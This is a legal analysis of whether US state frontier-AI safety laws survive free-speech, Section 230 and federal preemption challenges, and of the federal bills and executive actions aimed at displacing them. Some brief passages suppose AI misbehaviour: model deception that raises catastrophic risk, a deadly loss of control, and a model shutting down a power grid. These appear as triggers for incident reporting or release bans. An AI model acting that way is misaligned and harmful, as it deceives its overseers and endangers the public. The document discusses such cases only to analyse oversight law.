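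Federal appeals courts held in 2000 and 2001 that computer code can be speech protected by the First Amendment, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in the 2001 case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

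Model weights are more like the DVD program than an essay about programming. People mostly download them to run a model, and nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. But researchers also study weights and publish them to share their work, so a court could find that weights are partly expressive and still let the state regulate what they do.

### Publishing a safety protocol

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it require large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Of the main duties now in force, publishing the summaries is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because the summaries are plainly speech and must include judgments like those in the climate-risk reports.

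A developer's best argument is that the legislature has defined "catastrophic risk" and requires the company to discuss it in public, even if the company thinks the danger is imaginary. X Corp. won with a similar argument about categories the state had chosen. Bernal's reasoning about consumers also applies poorly to the parts of a framework that cover internal models, since nobody can buy those.

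California can answer that a developer may still write that the risk is negligible. It can add that the assessment concerns physical danger from the company's own product, whereas the children's law concerned exposure to other people's speech. If a court still applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling interest. California would find it harder to justify making the assessment public when the developer could send it to the state in confidence. It would answer that its officials include few experts and that outsiders can find mistakes those officials would miss.

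The framework is easier to defend because it mostly describes what a company does, such as how it tests models and protects their weights. Smith left open whether California could require social media companies to publish their terms of service and explain how they enforce them. A court could therefore block the risk summaries and leave the framework in place.

### Reporting an incident to the state

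The First Amendment still applies to incident reports that are kept confidential, but requiring them is fairly safe legally because they contain mostly basic facts. The Ninth Circuit contrasted California's required reports on risks to children with another state rule that makes large companies disclose how many privacy requests they receive, and it described those numbers as "purely factual information".

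The best objection is that consumers never see a confidential report, so the state cannot defend the requirement as helping them choose a product. If a court therefore classed the report as non-commercial speech, strict scrutiny might apply. The state would still have a strong case, because it cannot respond to a deadly loss of control it does not know about, and a short private report is about the least it could require.

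Reporting that a model's deception shows a "materially greater" catastrophic risk requires some opinion, whereas reporting a death usually does not. The regular confidential summaries of risk from internal models also require opinion, so they are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a report of an accident.

### Withholding a dangerous model

A developer of open-weight models would have the best case against a release ban like the one in SB 1047. It could argue that publishing weights is publishing information, and that the ban is therefore a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. It could also argue that the ban depends on the content of speech, because a model that gives weapons advice is dangerous because of what it tells people.

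The state's best reply is that it is regulating what a machine does, as in the DVD case. The same ban would cover a model that shuts down a power grid without conveying information to anyone. The developer could still publish its research, criticise the law and, if safeguards made the risk reasonable, offer the model through its own servers.

If a court treated releasing a model as fully protected speech, a ban on release would be harder to defend than any reporting duty, because it stops the speech altogether. But the developer would first have to convince the court that release is protected in this way, which is disputed. A company challenging a requirement to publish a risk summary would not have to make that argument, because it is already settled that such a summary is speech.

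### Where Section 230 might matter

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. It is unlikely to block the main duties in SB 53, because a safety framework is the developer's own document. The trial judge in X Corp.'s case rejected a Section 230 claim against AB 587, reasoning that the law penalised companies for failing to make disclosures, not for how they moderated content. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question.

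This legal protection may not cover a chatbot's answers either. A search engine mostly links to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes new text, so a court could hold the chatbot's developer at least partly responsible for creating that text.

Section 230 would matter more to websites such as Hugging Face that host other people's models. If a state held such a site liable for models its users uploaded, as New York's failed licensing bill would have done, the site could argue that Section 230 bars such liability. The state would have to persuade a court that it was regulating the distribution of a dangerous tool, not the publication of someone else's information.

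## Can Congress or the president stop the states?

Congress can displace nearly any state AI law by passing a statute. The president cannot do this by executive order, but he can sue states, put some conditions on federal money and ask agencies for new rules. As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of its members' several proposals to override the states' frontier AI laws. California's law was still in force, and New York's and Illinois' were about to take effect.

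### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state laws expressly by specifying in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts then interpret the wording, and a single word can decide whether a state law remains in force.

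Field preemption happens when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. Nuclear safety is the standard example. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear plants. But it let California suspend the building of new plants, because the state said its concern was the cost of dealing with their waste.

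Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, a federal law might require a developer to keep certain test results secret while a state law requires the developer to publish them.

Field and conflict preemption matter little for now because Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. Most of the debate has been about express preemption and whether a federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a ceiling also bars stricter state rules. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

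### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the defeat to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans.

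Opposition to the ban was less complete than the vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the proposal had an obvious weakness because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules.

The moratorium might also have faced a constitutional challenge. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass. A preemption clause has to regulate private parties, for instance by giving companies a right to be free of state rules. A court might have read the moratorium that way, but a statute that sets federal duties for developers and preempts additional state duties would be more likely to survive a challenge.

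### The order of December 2025

President Trump pursued the same goal in an executive order of December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". An executive order directs federal officials, and it can displace state law only if it rests on power given to the president by the Constitution or Congress. No statute authorises him to cancel state AI laws.

The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's judgment by reconsidering the cases of 51 Mexican nationals. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president alone could not impose that duty on the state.

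Trump's order therefore relied on indirect methods, starting with lawsuits. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" inconsistent with the order's policy, as Barnes & Thornburg quotes it. It also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). To win, the task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, not just that it conflicts with the president's policy.

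The order also told officials to withhold some remaining broadband funds from states with onerous AI laws, and to consider similar conditions on other grants. The Supreme Court allows funding conditions if Congress authorised them, they are clear, they relate to the programme's purpose and they do not coerce the states. In 1987 it let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* the court rejected a threat to withhold Medicaid money that made up over 10 per cent of the average state's budget. The broadband money is closer in size to the highway money, but a state could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition of receiving it.

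The order's third method was agency rules. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful output. A valid agency rule can displace state law just as a statute can, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency. The FCC's main statute concerns communication by wire and radio, so its authority over how a developer tests for biological dangers is doubtful. The deception argument also fits SB 53 poorly, because that law does not tell developers what their models must answer.

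The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. It argues that no president or agency can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone, but an agency could if Congress gave it the power.

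The order also asked for a draft federal statute that would displace conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own purchase and use of AI. Those exceptions limited only what the president would ask of Congress and did not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### The Justice Department in Colorado

The order named one state law as a problem, Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit against the act, the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

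The court paused enforcement three days later, before any judge had considered that argument, and Colorado replaced the law in May. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expected both xAI and the department to challenge the new version too.

The intervention may have added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they had been trying to revise the law for two years. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that the intervention might be the start of a federal effort to achieve through lawsuits what Congress had refused to enact. Even if it is, the equal-protection argument poses little threat to the frontier laws, which do not concern discrimination. The task force would need a free-speech or Commerce Clause argument to challenge those laws, and existing federal law gives it little basis for claiming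 preemption.

### The draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would set federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

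The federal rules came largely from the states. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. They would have had to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would have judged whether a framework was adequate and whether the company followed it.

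The sponsors described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) listed California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks, separately as laws to preempt. Roll Call found no such distinction in the draft. The two groups differed in what would replace them, since the draft had federal versions of the frontier laws' main duties but only voluntary standards in place of watermarks.

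SB 942 also shows how hard it is to separate development from use. The sponsors promised to preserve laws on deployment, but they counted part of the bill's watermarking requirement as regulating development, even though the requirement seems to apply to a finished product.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". The three-year limit partly addressed that complaint. If Congress had enacted the draft on January 1, 2027, the bar would have expired on January 1, 2030, and states could have resumed enforcing laws they had not repealed. But three years is a long time in AI, since GPT-4 was the leading model three years before the draft.

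### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the revised version. Obernolte introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

The new bill dropped the general bar on state laws about development. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, though the bill does not name them. Because SB 53's obligations already exist, California could argue that they are not "new" and that the clause reaches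 only later laws. The bill's preemption section has no expiry date, unlike the June draft's.

The table gives the likely effect on particular state rules, going by the bill's text.

| State rule | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- |
| Published safety frameworks (California, New York, Illinois) | Displaced by a federal framework |
| 72-hour incident reports (New York, Illinois) | Displaced by federal reports |
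| Annual audits (Illinois) | Displaced by federal audits |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | Probably survives, because it concerns employees' disclosures |
| Training-data summaries (California's AB 2013) | Probably survive, because they do not concern catastrophic risk |
| A ban on releasing dangerous models, as in SB 1047 | Not expressly displaced, but open to a conflict argument |
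| Ordinary negligence claims | Survive as generally applicable law |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the FRONTIER Act gives employees no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation. If Congress passed the newer bill, whistleblower protection would still depend heavily on the state an employee worked in.

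The federal duties would be stronger than the state ones in several ways. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody had been hurt, which would close the largest gap in the state reporting rules. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition could include a heavily funded start-up that falls below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. The biggest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed outside organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate.

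The Secretary of Commerce would also gain the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The state frontier laws give nobody this power. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

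The bill would let officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, even if smaller models became dangerous. On a literal reading, it would also prevent a state from requiring a report when thieves took the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because its ban on state incident rules covers any "AI model". The federal reporting duty would not cover that model either.

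State attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that ignored its duties for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with perhaps $1 million under SB 53. But for violations of the outside-assessment rules, a federal lawsuit would put a state's case on hold, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

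### The Senate draft and the proposals of November

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the attack involving an OpenAI model and Hugging Face by pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Meanwhile, the Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different Senate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks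 could tell which state laws it would override.

These terms resemble SB 1047's more than SB 53's because they include a duty to prevent harm and give federal officials power over model releases. Such a statute might protect a state better than the disclosure law it preempted, provided that federal officials used that power.

In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework on catastrophic risk. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

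On November 19 the debate moved towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Revisions that Trahan proposed the same day would also let states keep stronger rules. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline, and Beyer was asking experts for comments on the forthcoming text.

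The November elections changed the prospects for all these proposals. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. It predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but says a federal standard is possible. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

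Democratic control probably makes a strict ceiling less likely but doesn't rule one out. Democrats helped write both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, though other Democrats led the opposition. Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. A floor that leaves SB 53 in place is the opposite of what he sought in his 2025 order.

### Federal testing and export controls

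In 2026, the federal government began influencing the release of frontier models without new legislation from Congress. Trump's June order set up voluntary federal reviews of new models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article published in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

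These actions overlap with the state laws but rarely conflict with them. A developer can let federal experts test a model and still publish the framework and risk summary that California requires. If the federal government orders the developer to withdraw the model, the developer can comply without breaking SB 53, because no state law requires a company to release a model. The developer's duties on internal use still apply while the model is withdrawn.

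State law and federal testing are most likely to conflict over secrecy. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, while federal testers may want their findings kept confidential. SB 53 allows developers to redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law, which should prevent most direct conflicts, though the public would learn less. SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but a voluntary review before release is not such a rule.

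The FRONTIER Act would restrict this informal federal power as well as state power. Federal officials, including the president, could limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. The government could no longer use export controls to force a withdrawal over such a risk, and would have to give its reasons, meet deadlines, and face court review.

### The case for one national rule

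Supporters of a national rule first cite cost. Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But neither that announcement nor the sponsors' summaries estimate the patchwork's cost, and good public figures on the cost of complying with the frontier laws are lacking.

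Suppose each additional state law cost a developer $500,000 a year in staff and legal fees. Fifty different laws would cost $25 million a year, which is 5 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million and 0.25 per cent for one with $10 billion. The three existing laws would cost at most $1.5 million, and probably less because they share most of their definitions. The FRONTIER Act's continuous outside assessments could easily cost a very large developer more than $1.5 million a year. The cost argument therefore applies mainly to laws that states might pass later. It is more persuasive for rules on hiring or chatbots, where states have taken different approaches, than for frontier safety.

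The second argument is national security. Representative Erin Houchin warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, classified information about weapons and control over exports, so it can investigate a foreign theft of model weights far better than California can. That is a strong reason for federal action, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring reports, since a state can pass a report on to federal agencies. There is also little evidence that publishing a safety framework slows a developer down.

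The best argument for a national rule is that the federal government can afford more expertise than most states. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which had $15 million. At $200,000 a person, that would pay for 500 staff instead of 75, and few states could afford even the smaller number. One well-funded office would also spare fifty attorneys general from trying to hire the same specialists. However, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that the draft gave the center a quasi-regulatory role, which is new work for a body that has mainly handled testing and voluntary standards.

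Another risk of a national rule is that it works only if the administration in power is willing to enforce it. Trahan's office acknowledged this when it defended enforcement by state attorneys general, saying the federal government should not be "a single point of failure". The same reasoning supports letting states write some rules, because if federal officials weaken a duty, state attorneys general cannot enforce the original version.

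### The case for state rules

Congress's record is the simplest argument for letting the states act. After years of warnings, it still had no frontier safety statute at the end of 2026, and the one binding federal reporting rule ended with a change of president. Supporters of preemption can reply that this argument no longer applies once Congress acts, and that a bill like the FRONTIER Act would do more than the state laws it displaced. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers SB 53 to the federal bill on its merits, but it doesn't address what happens when the technology changes and the statute needs amending. Under a federal ceiling on state rules, the states would have to wait for Congress again.

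States can also try different rules and learn from one another. The federal bills are good evidence that this works, at least for drafting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely followed the state laws' definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also has annual compliance audits like Illinois' and a public list of developers like New York's.

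The three state laws are too similar to show much about which approach works best, and two have not yet taken effect. Developers also offer the same models nationwide, so researchers cannot isolate a law's effects by comparing California with a state that has no such law, such as Ohio. Congress has already copied the states' wording, before the laws' effects could be known.

The third argument is accountability. State legislators are closer to the people harmed and can respond to a local disaster without persuading a majority of Congress. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labour federation, told MeriTalk that restricting states' ability to protect workers was "not acceptable". The best reply is Frazier's point that one state's rule can affect people elsewhere who had no vote on it. But a federal ceiling would also stop those people's own state legislators from protecting them.

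A federal floor would meet most of these concerns. It would protect people in states with no frontier law, use federal expertise, and still let a state act if Congress fell behind. Developers would lose some uniformity, but not much while the state laws are so alike. If states began to impose incompatible training rules, the case for a federal ceiling on those rules would be much stronger.
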